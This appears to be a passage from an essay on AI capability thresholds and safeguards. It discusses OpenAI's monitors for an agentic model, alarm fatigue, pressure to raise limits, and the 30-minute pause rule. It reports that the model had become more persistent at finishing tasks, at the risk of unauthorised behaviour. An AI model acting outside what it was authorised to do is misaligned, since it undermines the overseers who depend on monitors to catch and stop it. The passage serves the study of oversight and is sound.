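OpenAI's safeguards for Astra could cause alarm fatigue among users. The company expects its monitors to interrupt some legitimate tasks, and users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent may have to review an action before the task continues. A user who has approved 20 harmless actions will probably review the next one less carefully.

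### Pressure on the limits

The table of priors and costs can be used to judge a late request to move a limit. Suppose an ability scores 30, and a manager argues that the limit of 28 was always too low and should be 31. Raising the limit by three tasks is equivalent to claiming that a miss has a tenth of the agreed cost, or that gains are ten times rarer than assumed. The manager may be right, but should have to defend that claim openly, and the new limit should apply only to later scores.

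Competitors add to the pressure. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, find that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The people who would resist a change also need a secure position. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

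Limits can hold under commercial pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behavior. The bar concerned the model's conduct rather than its ability.

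Gekker and colleagues give three requirements for a capability threshold: it should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to a real threat, and let experts agree on whether a result has crossed it. OpenAI's Critical level is weak on the last of these, because experts can disagree about what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one. In the hypothetical programme, the developer would write down the following before the first test:

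- the tasks, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts;
- the assumed costs and priors, and the limits that follow from them;
- the follow-up test for each limit, and who pays for it;
- the evidence that would lift each safeguard;
- what happens if nobody reaches a decision in time.

The last item matters because delay usually favours whoever wants to carry on. When OpenAI's monitoring of its own research detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A capability test can allow more time, so in the programme, provisional safeguards could take effect automatically seven days after a result of 55 or more, unless a named person has signed a written reason for holding them back.
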